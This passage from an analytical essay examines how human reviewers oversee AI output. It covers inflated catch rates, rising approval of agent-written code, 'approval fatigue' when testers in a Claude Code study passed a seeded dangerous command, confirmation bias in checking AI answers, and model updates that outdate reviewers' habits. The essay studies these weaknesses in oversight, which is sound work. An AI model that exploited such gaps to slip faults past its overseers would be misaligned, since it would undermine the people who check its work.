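| The two figures, and a message after round 1 if their answer was wrong | 42% |
| The two figures, and a running summary of the results | 44% |
| A running summary of the results | 41% |

The students with the two figures started at an average of 64%, so they corrected less than half of their error. They had more information than the second group but did worse, apparently because the figures led them to an answer they felt sure of. In another version, students could lock in their answer at any point and stop seeing feedback. Half of those with the figures did so within 20 rounds, compared with 6% of those without. Esponda and colleagues estimate that overconfidence in the first answer and inattention to the feedback mattered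 about equally.

People who use a decision aid may well be in the same position as the students with the figures. A vendor might say that its fault alerts are 80% accurate. If only 15% of cases have faults, and the software is equally accurate on good and faulty cases, most of its alerts will be false. A user who thinks each alert has an 80% chance of being right will rely on the alerts too much, and the experiment suggests that a long run of false alerts would only partly correct this mistake. A professional has more reason to care than a student playing for $25, but the students' task was much easier than learning from bail cases, because they faced the same problem every time and saw every outcome whatever they answered.

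The experiment tested two remedies that are easy to provide. Telling students once that their first answer was wrong brought them almost to the correct one, and a running summary worked nearly as well. An agency could similarly send staff a regular tally of how often each kind of decision turned out badly, since few people will work this out from memory.

But a tally may not make decision-makers less confident. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Reports from the training school showed that his unit's predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt he could tell how each new candidate would do.

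Overconfidence can also stop people from consulting a tool. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked people to judge from five cues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could look up the answer of an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did, and they were less accurate than the equation. So experienced staff who stop looking at a score may still benefit from it.

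### What a reviewer's record leaves out

Human reviewers have a problem similar to the bail judge's. Suppose an AI system produces 100 faulty outputs in a month. The reviewer catches 60 and passes the other 40, of which 10 later come to light, perhaps because customers complain. Her employer now knows of 70 faults, of which she caught 60, so she appears to catch 86% of faults when she actually catches 60%.

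More generally, if she catches a share c of all faults, and a share d of those she misses later comes to light, her recorded catch rate is

**c / (c + d × (1 − c))**

| True catch rate | Share of missed faults that come to light | Recorded catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 60% | 25% | 86% |
| 40% | 25% | 73% |
| 40% | 10% | 87% |

The record is accurate only if every missed fault comes to light. If her catch rate falls from 60% to 40%, and the share of missed faults that come to light falls from 25% to 10%, her record improves slightly when it should get worse. Both rates might fall if the system's faults became harder to notice, since customers would overlook more of them too.

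The ten known misses are also a poor guide to the other thirty. Customers notice a wrong price or a rude reply more readily than a plausible but false answer. A reviewer who learns from complaints will get better at finding the faults that customers would have reported anyway. The complaint may also arrive weeks later, when she no longer remembers why she approved the output.

An employer can measure how often a reviewer misses faults by having someone recheck a random sample of the outputs she passed, or by placing known errors among her real cases. Suppose she reviewed 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, and passed all 900 good ones and 40 faulty ones. Rechecking a tenth of the 940 she passed should turn up about four faults, and multiplying by ten gives about 40, the number she missed.

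But the sample could easily contain one fault or eight by chance, which would make her estimated catch rate 86% or 43%. An employer can therefore learn little about how good one reviewer is from a month of such checks, and would need to combine results from several months or several reviewers. Even a few rechecked cases could be useful feedback, because she may discover a type of fault she didn't know she was missing.

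### Feedback from audits

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a large audit system of this kind at Meta, covering AI agents that answer customers' questions on behalf of businesses. A human reviewer and an AI checker each assess a sample of the conversations, and the reviewer doesn't see the checker's answer first. If they disagree, another reviewer looks at both answers and decides. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.

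Luo and Gao measure reviewers by their net detection rate, which is the share of faulty cases a reviewer flags minus the share of good cases she flags by mistake. A reviewer who flags 60% of the faulty cases and 10% of the good ones scores 0.5. One who passes everything scores 0, as does, on average, one who flags cases at random. Luo and Gao don't use the rate of agreement with the audit because it can be high even when reviewers find no faults. If 10 conversations in 100 are faulty, a reviewer who passes everything agrees with a perfect audit 90% of the time. For judgments about success, such as whether the agent fully solved the customer's problem, they calculate the net detection rate with success as the thing to detect.

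Luo and Gao tracked human reviewers on four kinds of judgment over four and a half months, and the reviewers' net detection rate rose by 0.11 to 0.16 across the four. The largest rise was in spotting conversations where the agent could have done better with the information it had. Judging from the published figures, that rate appears to have risen from a little under 0.5 to a little over 0.6. The AI checker also improved on all four.

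This is consistent with people learning once they find out about their mistakes, but the study can't show that they did. Luo and Gao warn that the guidelines, the AI checker, the reviewers' training and the audit samples all changed during the same months. The results also come from one agent in one locale. Staffing could also explain them. Meta reassigned reviewers more than 70 times based on regular tests on cases with gold labels (answers treated as correct), and moving people to work they are better at raises the average even if nobody learns anything. Giving audit results to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, while keeping everything else the same, would show how much the feedback contributes.

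The case for using audits to discover mistakes is stronger. On one product, human reviewers found only 24% of the conversations in which the business had not supplied the information the agent needed. After an investigation, they found 81%. The AI checker had been in use for more than a year when Luo and Gao's team first compared it with the audit's answers on live conversations. On failures that were the agent's own fault, it scored −0.022, no better than chance. Its separate parts had all looked acceptable, and the people working alongside it had been making up for its weakness.

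A reviewer who disagrees with the audit may be right. In Meta's system, a disagreement can lead to a change in the guidelines or the AI checker, and experts revised some of the gold labels. When a correct answer is counted as a mistake, the reviewer gets feedback that is prompt and clear but misleading, as the typhoid doctor did.

Over the next ten weeks, the scores of both the reviewers and the AI checker stayed roughly flat. After that, the reviewers' answers matched the audit's on all four judgments. Luo and Gao conclude that the reviewers' accuracy could no longer be measured, not that it was perfect. From then on, the reviewers could not learn from the audit about any mistakes they might still be making.

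## Whether reviewers who approve more AI work have learned or stopped checking

A reviewer who rarely hears about errors she missed sees what looks like a long run of good output, so she is likely to approve more of it and check it less closely. She may have learned that the AI system seldom fails, in which case she has gained tool skill. Or approving may have become a habit that she would keep even if the system got worse.

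### When it makes sense to check less

Checking takes time that a reviewer could spend on something else. For a given output, it is worth doing if

**chance of a fault × chance that checking catches it × harm of a missed fault > cost of checking**

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and catches 60% of faults, and each fault that gets through takes 200 minutes to repair. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of a fault is above 10 / (0.6 × 200) = 8.3%. A newcomer who guesses that 20% of outputs are faulty should check them all. If she learns that the true figure is 5%, an average check takes 10 minutes and saves only 6 minutes of repairs, so she is right to stop checking, and her employer is better off when she does.

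Experience also changes how long a check takes and how many faults it catches. A practised reviewer who catches 90% of faults in 5 minutes should check whenever the chance of a fault is above 2.8%, so reviewers who get better at checking have a reason to check more. The threshold also falls as the harm from a missed fault rises. If a missed fault leads to 2,000 minutes of lost time instead of 200, the newcomer should check whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.83%.

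A reviewer can check a few outputs more closely and the rest less closely. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously.

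The rule's weakness is that a reviewer needs to know the current fault rate, which she learns by checking. Suppose she handles 200 outputs a month, and a software update raises the fault rate from 5% to 15%. If she were still checking everything, the faults she finds would rise from about 6 a month to 18, and she would surely notice. If she had stopped checking, she would now be losing a net 8 minutes per output, or 1,600 minutes a month, and would not know unless somebody complained.

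She could keep checking a random 20 outputs a month, which takes a net 80 minutes while faults are rare. This is a small precaution, but it gives only weak evidence of whether the fault rate has risen. At the higher fault rate, she would find about two faults in those 20 outputs, and in roughly one month in seven she would find none. A reviewer can therefore stop checking for good reasons and still not be checking long after those reasons no longer apply.

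### Reviews of code written by AI agents

The most detailed evidence on reduced scrutiny comes from Yu and colleagues, who analysed 11,429 code reviews written by 400 reviewers over seven months of 2025. Each reviewer had handled at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
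| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without giving a verdict. The 14.5-point rise in approval is larger than the 6.7-point rise between the earlier and later halves of people's reviews only because it compares the two ends of the same trend. Approval rose among 52% of reviewers, fell among 28% and did not change among 20%.

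Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have come to trust the agents because their code had a good record, they may have approved code to clear a growing backlog, or they may have fallen into the habit of inspecting less after many good experiences. Yu and colleagues favour habit, made worse by workload, mainly because of changes in how many comments reviewers wrote. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose rate barely moved wrote about as many. Yu and colleagues argue that if trust were the whole explanation, reviewers would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

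This argument has two problems. First, how much a reviewer comments depends on the faults she finds as well as the effort she makes. She has to explain a request for changes but can approve without comment, so better code alone would lead the same reviewers to approve more and comment less. Second, a reviewer who has good reason to trust an agent should inspect its code less, as the checking rule shows, so justified trust and thoughtless habit would both reduce effort.

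The approval rate is also a share of reviews, not of pull requests, so it can rise even if every pull request still ends in approval. If a reviewer used to submit two reviews with comments before approving and now submits one, her rate rises from a third to a half.

The evidence on backlog is limited. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. That includes time in the queue, and nobody recorded how long people spent reading the code. Longer waits had almost no correlation with approval.

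Yu and colleagues also looked at code written by people in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved human-written code more often than AI-written code (37.8% versus 30.7%). By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, while the rate for AI-written code was about 10 points higher and still rising. So reviewers had not become more lenient in general, as they presumably would have if they were tired or overworked. But better agents would explain the divergence just as well as a habit of relaxing only with AI-written code. The human-written code may also have changed, if developers gave the easy jobs to agents and kept the hard ones.

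Two further checks do little to settle the matter. The typical pull request did not get smaller, but a change of the same length can be better written. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done rather than with the date, which seems to count against the idea that the agents had simply improved. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the two effects are hard to separate with a median of 17 reviews per person. All four main agents received updates during those months.

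The study didn't measure whether the approved code worked, so its results can't distinguish justified trust from habit. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, which makes sense if they approve code out of habit but wastes their experience if they have learned which code to trust. They also suggest showing reviewers their own approval trend next to the defects that appeared later, which would be useful in either case.

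### How people supervise coding agents

Someone working directly with a coding agent can approve its actions one at a time, or let it run and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

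Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users change how they supervise the agent rather than stop supervising it. That may be right, but interruptions are a poor measure of how closely people watch. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing permission, so she has little need to interrupt it. When she lets it run, she will have to interrupt it to stop some of the steps she would have refused, even if she is watching no more closely. In a sample of interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have trusted the agent from early on.

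Between August and December 2025, interventions by the company's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is weak evidence that less intervention can go with better results, because Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and better models could explain both changes.

Seeding faults, or placing known errors among real cases, tests attention more directly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

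Anthropic used these results to promote an automated check that blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more, raising the share to 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command could not harm them, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The decline also happened within a single session, so it could disappear after a night's sleep, and it doesn't show what a year of use would do. Even so, a catch rate of 17% near the start means that most people were hardly reading the requests even before they had time to get tired.

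Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because nearly all commands are harmless, and people seem to save their attention for plans, where they have more to disagree with. But when faults are rare and very harmful, a good record gives users the least reason to check less. Suppose reading a command takes six seconds and would stop 60% of the dangerous ones, each of which would waste 10,000 minutes of work. By the checking rule, reading every command is worthwhile if more than one in 60,000 is dangerous. A user who has approved 5,000 commands, all harmless, cannot tell from that experience whether the rate exceeds that.

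### Careful checking that misses the fault

More effort helps only if it leads people to find the faults. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people knew that an AI's answers were usually but not always correct. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the AI answered 75% of the questions correctly.

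In one experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by copying the AI. Half of them had read the AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This made no measurable difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. In 72 conversations, the AI was originally wrong but the person went on to give the right answer. In 40 of these, the person had caught the AI contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both.

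The other experiment allowed much more thorough checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, or about 16 hours per person in total. Half also got a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up to test its answer. The freelancers got 73% right with the list and 74% without it. On average, they did no better than they would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

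After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their judgment was of some use. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer can contain several true statements, and people may have become more confident each time they verified one. The last 39 participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent their confidence in wrong answers from rising.

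Some of the effect may come from the questions themselves. Where GPT-4 was wrong, the easiest web pages to find may have been misleading too, even for people who had never seen its answer. Ten other people researched the questions without AI help and got 73% right on average, but their scores varied too widely to be much use as a comparison. Two of them did better than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers.

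The freelancers spent far longer on each answer than most reviewers could, so an employer who measured their effort would have been impressed. But reviewers can spend a long time, open many pages and write many comments, and still catch few errors. Recchia and colleagues compared people's beliefs at different stages of each question rather than comparing early questions with late ones, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the freelancers got better at checking over the weeks.

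A common proposal for reducing such bias is debate, in which two advocates argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. There is little evidence that people get better at judging debates with practice, because most experiments compare debate with other ways of presenting an argument. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after hearing one person argue for one answer. Half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time, and the best two made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates. When judges differ this much in ability, their average accuracy could rise over time just because weaker judges dropped out.

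Judges sometimes improve while considering a single case. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) followed people who started from an erroneous view. They were right 33% of the time before a debate, 40% after it, and 42% after discussing it with two AI judges. Their average confidence rose from 61 to 73, so they ended up far more confident than accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which concerned COVID-19, hearing from a single AI adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right, and debate did this less. But correcting a judgment during one debate does not necessarily teach a person anything that helps in later ones.

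### Faults that people notice only when software points to them

Reviewers may also miss faults because they don't know where to look. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company reviews 15-second product advertisements made by AI. A typical fault is a suitcase with a wheel in the wrong place. AI checkers compare each scene with the catalogue photos and list possible faults. The reviewer accepts or rejects each one and adds any others she notices.

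Five of the company's staff reviewed 120 advertisements with the AI's findings on screen. Two people later reviewed 60 of the same advertisements with the findings hidden.

| Who reviewed the 60 advertisements | AI findings | Scenes marked as showing the product wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the original reviewers | Shown | 58% |
| A reviewer new to the advertisements | Hidden | 33% |
| One of the original reviewers, two weeks later | Hidden | 19% |
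| The same original reviewer, first time | Shown | 57% |

The study mainly compares the majority verdict's 58% with 26%, the average for the two people who worked without the findings. These are different measures and mostly come from different people. The fairest comparison is between the returning reviewer's two attempts, 57% and 19%, although that is only one person.

The order of the two attempts matters because reviewers always worked with the findings hidden on the second. Agarwaal and colleagues argue that remembering the findings would, if anything, have narrowed the gap, but boredom could have widened it. Without the findings, the returning reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20, and the median time per advertisement fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. But the gap was already 36 points in the first 20, before the reviewer began to rush, and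 the share of scenes the newcomer marked did not fall. In reviews without findings that took at least 4.1 minutes, the median time with findings, reviewers still marked only 35% of scenes.

It is uncertain whether the extra marks were correct, because nobody independently labelled the scenes in these advertisements. Reviewers could accept a finding and copy it into their answer with one click, so some of the marks could reflect over-reliance. The product checker was also run on 120 scenes from other advertisements, which people had labelled without seeing the AI's output. It flagged 26 of the 29 faulty scenes, but also 30 of the 91 good ones. Fewer than half of those flags were right, yet reviewers accepted 75% of the checker's product findings.

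Agarwaal and colleagues point out that flags are right more often when more of the scenes are faulty, so what looks like over-reliance may be justified. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many scenes were faulty, though they do not make it themselves. The checker flagged 68% of the scenes in the 60 advertisements. If it caught faults and raised false alarms at the same rates as on the labelled scenes, about 62% of the scenes were faulty. The 58% that the majority marked would then be about right, and unaided reviewers would have missed more than half of the faults. If the checker wrongly flagged half of the good scenes instead of a third, only about 45% were faulty, and at least 13 of the majority's 58 percentage points were mistakes. Even then, unaided reviewers would have missed at least two-fifths of the faults.

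Reviewers rejected many of the software's suggestions, including 153 of its 187 findings about mispronounced words. A tool's lasting value may lie in directing attention. A person may miss a misplaced wheel in a short video, however many videos she has watched, yet recognise it as soon as somebody points to it. If so, practice would not make the tool unnecessary, because she can already judge the fault and only needs a prompt to look.

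The returning reviewer's results are consistent with this. This person had just worked through the advertisements with the AI's findings, and marked fewer scenes without them than the newcomer did. The same result could come from a negative skilling effect, if the reviewer had got used to waiting for the software to point out faults, or from a difference in strictness between the two people. With only one person in each group, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

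Showing reviewers the AI's findings may also draw their attention away from faults it missed. Among scenes that more than one reviewer saw with the findings on screen, 29 had product problems that reviewers marked but the AI had not flagged. Only one reviewer marked the problem in 26 of those 29 scenes, compared with 30 of the 260 problems that the AI had flagged. Reviewers may have looked less carefully at scenes without a finding, or the unflagged problems may have been harder to see, and some may not have been real.

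## Whether practice keeps its value when AI systems change

A bail judge who has heard 5,000 cases can expect most of what she learned to still be useful next year, because people's reasons for missing court change slowly. A reviewer of AI output can be less sure of this, because she learns how one version of a system goes wrong and the developer may replace that version within months.

A reviewer's experience could lose its value if the system she reviews starts to make different errors, the tool that helps her improves, or the work becomes too hard for her to check.

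### When the reviewed system makes different errors

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 answers a month from a customer-service system that is right 90% of the time. She has learned that most errors are in the 300 answers about refunds, so she checks all of those, catches 80% of their errors, and skips the other 700. Then the developer releases a version that is right 93% of the time. It handles refunds much better but makes 40 new errors in answers about delivery dates, which she doesn't check.

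| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the 300 refund answers | 90 | 20 |
| Faults in the other 700 answers | 10 | 50 |
| Faults she misses | 28 | 54 |
| Faults a newcomer misses by checking 300 answers at random | 76 | 53 |

The new version makes fewer errors, but nearly twice as many reach customers. Knowing where to look let her catch 48 more of the old version's errors a month than a newcomer who checked the same number of answers equally well. That knowledge gives her no advantage with the new version. Checking every answer would cut the number of errors she misses to 14 but more than triple her work.

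Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. The true answers were random, so workers could learn only when to trust Marvin, not how to judge the objects. Marvin might, for example, be wrong about blue squares and right about everything else.

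The AI system, Marvin, was right 80% of the time at first. Halfway through the 150 objects, some workers got a version that was right 85% of the time. When the new version only removed some of the old errors, the workers' scores improved. When it also made errors where the old version had been right, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had not changed, because they had to relearn its weaknesses.

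An outdated habit could cost a worker most of her earnings. If she knew exactly when to trust the old version, she would earn 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object, and the same knowledge of the new version would earn her only 3.4 cents. But if all the errors moved to objects she had learned to trust, and she didn't notice, she would earn 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents. Bansal and colleagues do not report this worst case, which is calculated from the payments. The game was also easier than real reviewing in one way, because workers saw the result of every choice, whereas a reviewer gets no feedback on the answers she skips.

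### How often updates break correct answers

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score for updates: the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan default and deaths in hospital, first on 200 past cases and then on 5,000. The predictions improved, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A model trained on 200 cases is very weak, so an update to a mature product may well turn fewer correct answers into wrong ones.

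Newer language models also get some cases wrong that their predecessors got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether documents are relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the cases that its predecessor, Llama 3, had judged correctly, while Llama 3 got wrong 21.8% of the cases that Llama 3.1 judged correctly. These figures imply that Llama 3.1 made about 19% more correct judgments. With another set of instructions, switching versions lost a much larger share of correct judgments for nearly all the model families.

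An update with a high compatibility score can still cause serious problems. In the customer-service example, the new version keeps 860 of the old one's 900 correct answers, a score of 0.956, but it does harm because all 40 new errors are in answers that the reviewer skips. She would be much better off if the developer could tell her which answers an update was likely to break. However, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in how models answer multiple-choice and mathematics questions and found none that works universally.

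Developers can also train the new version to avoid new errors. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the usual measure of error that training tries to reduce:

**new loss = usual loss + λ × usual loss on cases the old version got right**

If λ is 2, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts three times as much as any other mistake. In their tests, developers could often make an update more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could reduce accuracy a good deal. An organisation that rents a model from a large AI company cannot control this choice.

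### Noticing that something has changed

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't tell why a new version answers differently from the old one. He imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better. A doctor who works at two hospitals could have the same problem if each hospital updates its copy of the tool using data from its own patients. *Update Opacity* (2026) extends the idea to other changes, such as a redesigned screen or a new oversight procedure, after which people may still rely on what they learned about the earlier system.

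Hatherley considers "update cards" that would tell users what had changed, such as a tool's error rates or the mix of cases used to train it. He doubts that such general information would help with a particular patient, and thinks it could overload busy users. But even the date of an update is useful. Suppose that before the update, the customer-service reviewer spot-checked 700 of the answers she normally skips and found 10 faults, and that she has since spot-checked 70 and found 5. Together, her checks give a fault rate of 15 in 770, or 1.9%. If she knows when the system changed, she can use only the later checks and estimate a rate of 5 in 70, or 7.1%.

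A user may still be slow to change her mind about an AI system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. If the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 95% to 85%, they would have lowered it only to about 90%.

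People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. After each round of corrections, most of them compared the old agent with an updated one and chose which to keep. They had read that updates could make the agent worse. When an update made it worse overall, people who saw both versions on the board they had just corrected chose the better one only 42.0% of the time, less often than chance. People who saw both versions on the board where the scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations.

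An employer could similarly show reviewers the cases on which the old and new versions of the AI system disagree most. But Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because their game had a known scoring rule. In real work, software can easily list the disagreements, but somebody still has to find out which version is right.

Such updates weaken the view that practice makes assistance unnecessary, because some of what a reviewer learned stops being true. A formula fitted to the old version's faults will also be out of date, so updates don't automatically favour statistical predictions. They fit best with the view that exposure to a system changes what its users learn, for better or worse. The customer-service reviewer's habits made her far better than a newcomer before the update and very slightly worse after it.

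### When the support tool improves

Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant that stopped helping raters once they had practice. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now outdated, so the result doesn't show that a current assistant would fail to help practised raters.

On the 280 hard sentences, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time and practised raters working alone were right 74.1% of the time. A newer assistant might get 80% of the same sentences right. By the earlier formula, raters who deferred to it in 40% of disagreements would gain 0.4 × 5.9 = 2.4 percentage points. Routing would also change, because those sentences went to people only when the original AI had low confidence in its answers. A better AI would have high confidence on many of them and would leave people a different and probably smaller set. The original data can't show whether practised raters would beat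 the new AI on that set, or whether its quotations would help them. Jain and colleagues conclude that organisations will have to keep adjusting both the routing threshold and the form of help.

The leading AI model changes often. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines more than 50 tests of AI models into one index, reported in 2026 that GPT-4 had led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. From the end of that lead to June 2026, 17 other models took the lead, holding it for a median of about seven weeks and at most 98 days. Epoch AI also found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, though a rise in the index doesn't translate directly into better fact-checking.

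Seven weeks understates how long a tool stays in use, because organisations don't change supplier whenever a rival scores slightly higher, and some of the leads ended on differences too small to be statistically reliable. One supplier's release dates give a better estimate. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and then GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 by late April 2026, an average of about nine weeks apart. At that pace, a 17-month trial like the one in Colorado would cover about eight versions.

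Whether a person who practises becomes more accurate than the tool therefore depends on how fast both improve. Suppose her accuracy rises from 70% to 82% in a year, passing that of a tool that is right 80% of the time. If the supplier then replaces the tool with one that is right 90% of the time, its help is worth having again, even though her skill has not declined.

She may not use that help, because she learned to ignore the old tool. If she defers to the new one in only 10% of disagreements, she gains 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points. An equally skilled colleague who has never used the tool and defers in 40% of disagreements gains 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points. The habituation effect is 0.8 − 3.2 = −2.4 points, even though she was right to have a low opinion of the old tool.

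A more accurate checking tool can also be less useful than it looks if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable.

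Suppose 10 of every 100 outputs are faulty and an AI checker judges 90 of the 100 correctly. It would miss about one faulty output if its mistakes were unrelated to the faults, but five if half of its ten mistakes were on faulty outputs. In the second case, a reviewer who made different mistakes might add a great deal, even if she was less accurate overall than the checker.

Improvements in AI tools favour the view that experts keep needing statistical predictions, because a better tool can outperform people again however much they have practised. The view that practice can replace a tool could still hold where tools improve slowly or people have information that the tools lack. But a finding that practice made a tool unnecessary applies only to the version that people used.

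### When nobody can establish the right answer

A reviewer who can't tell whether she was right can still learn if someone else can tell her, perhaps after running a slow test or waiting for the outcome. If nobody can reliably determine the right answer, she has nothing to learn from, and an experimenter can't measure her accuracy or the tool's.

In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues discarded any sentence that one of the three trained fact-checkers thought did not need checking. They reviewed some of the remaining gold labels themselves and found them very accurate. But they expect experts to find it harder to provide such labels as AI improves, and suggest that there may already be no good way to get them for some questions, such as those about moral reasoning.

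Even fairly accurate labels can make a less accurate reviewer look better than an AI. Suppose that the labels for a set of true-or-false questions are right 95% of the time. An AI is right 97% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels. It will match the labels in 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 92.3% of cases. A reviewer who trained with the people who wrote the labels is right 93% of the time and shares all of their mistakes. She will match the labels in 98% of cases, because her answers differ from theirs only in the 2% that she alone gets wrong. She appears almost six points better than the AI, although she is four points less accurate, and practising against these labels would reinforce the mistakes she shares with them.

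Long mathematical proofs written by AI are an example of work that is too hard to check unaided. A proof may have so many steps that no mathematician could check them all in a reasonable time, and one bad step can invalidate the whole proof. Reading more such proofs won't solve this problem, because a reader who accepts a subtle mistake may never find out.

If someone writes the proof in a formal language, a proof assistant (a program such as Lean) can check that every step follows from the ones before it, much more reliably than a human reader could. But a person still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, a theorem about all objects with a certain property is trivially true if a mistake in the property's definition means that no such object exists. The program would accept the proof, and a reader who looked only at that result would think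 that the AI had proved something important.

With the software, the reviewer checks definitions instead of proof steps, and practice could still help her do this. A teacher could give her formal statements with known mistakes and tell her which ones she missed. That wouldn't provide an agreed answer when experts dispute what a new theorem means, or help with a long proof that nobody has formalized.

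Without reliable labels, people can't catch up with a tool in the way the practice view expects. The case for statistical prediction also weakens, because researchers needed known outcomes to show that formulas beat experts. The view that tools shape what people learn becomes more worrying. The lung-scan trainees learned from an AI that was usually right, which the researchers knew because they had the true diagnoses. If reviewers' only feedback comes from an AI, they may learn its mistakes as well, and nobody will be able to tell.

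### Skills that should carry over between models

Of the things a reviewer learns, knowledge of her subject should keep its value best when the model changes. Someone who can find a reliable source, design a test for a piece of code or spot a bad definition can do so whichever system produced the work. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' game could not gain such skills, so an update could make everything they had learned out of date. A real reviewer who can judge an answer for herself loses only her sense of where to look for errors, and she can rebuild it from the new errors she finds.

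The fact-checkers' improvement seems to be a skill of this kind, because it appeared among people working without the assistant. But all the sentences came from one generation of Google's chatbot. Some of the improvement could have come from learning that chatbot's typical errors, and the improvement would then be smaller with sentences from a newer model.

Knowledge of one model's typical errors may partly carry over to another. "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" mainly measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A reviewer who knows what a plausible wrong answer looks like may therefore recognise it in another model's output, particularly if the same developer made both models. But this measure doesn't show that the models err on the same questions, so it gives her less reason to keep skipping the same cases when the model changes.

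A reviewer's sense of how often the system fails is the riskiest thing to carry over to a new model, because it determines how much she checks. She may waste hours checking a good model because she remembers a poor one, or let a new type of fault through for months because the old model was good. The habit of checking a few random cases does carry over, and it is most useful just after an update, when her old estimate is least reliable.

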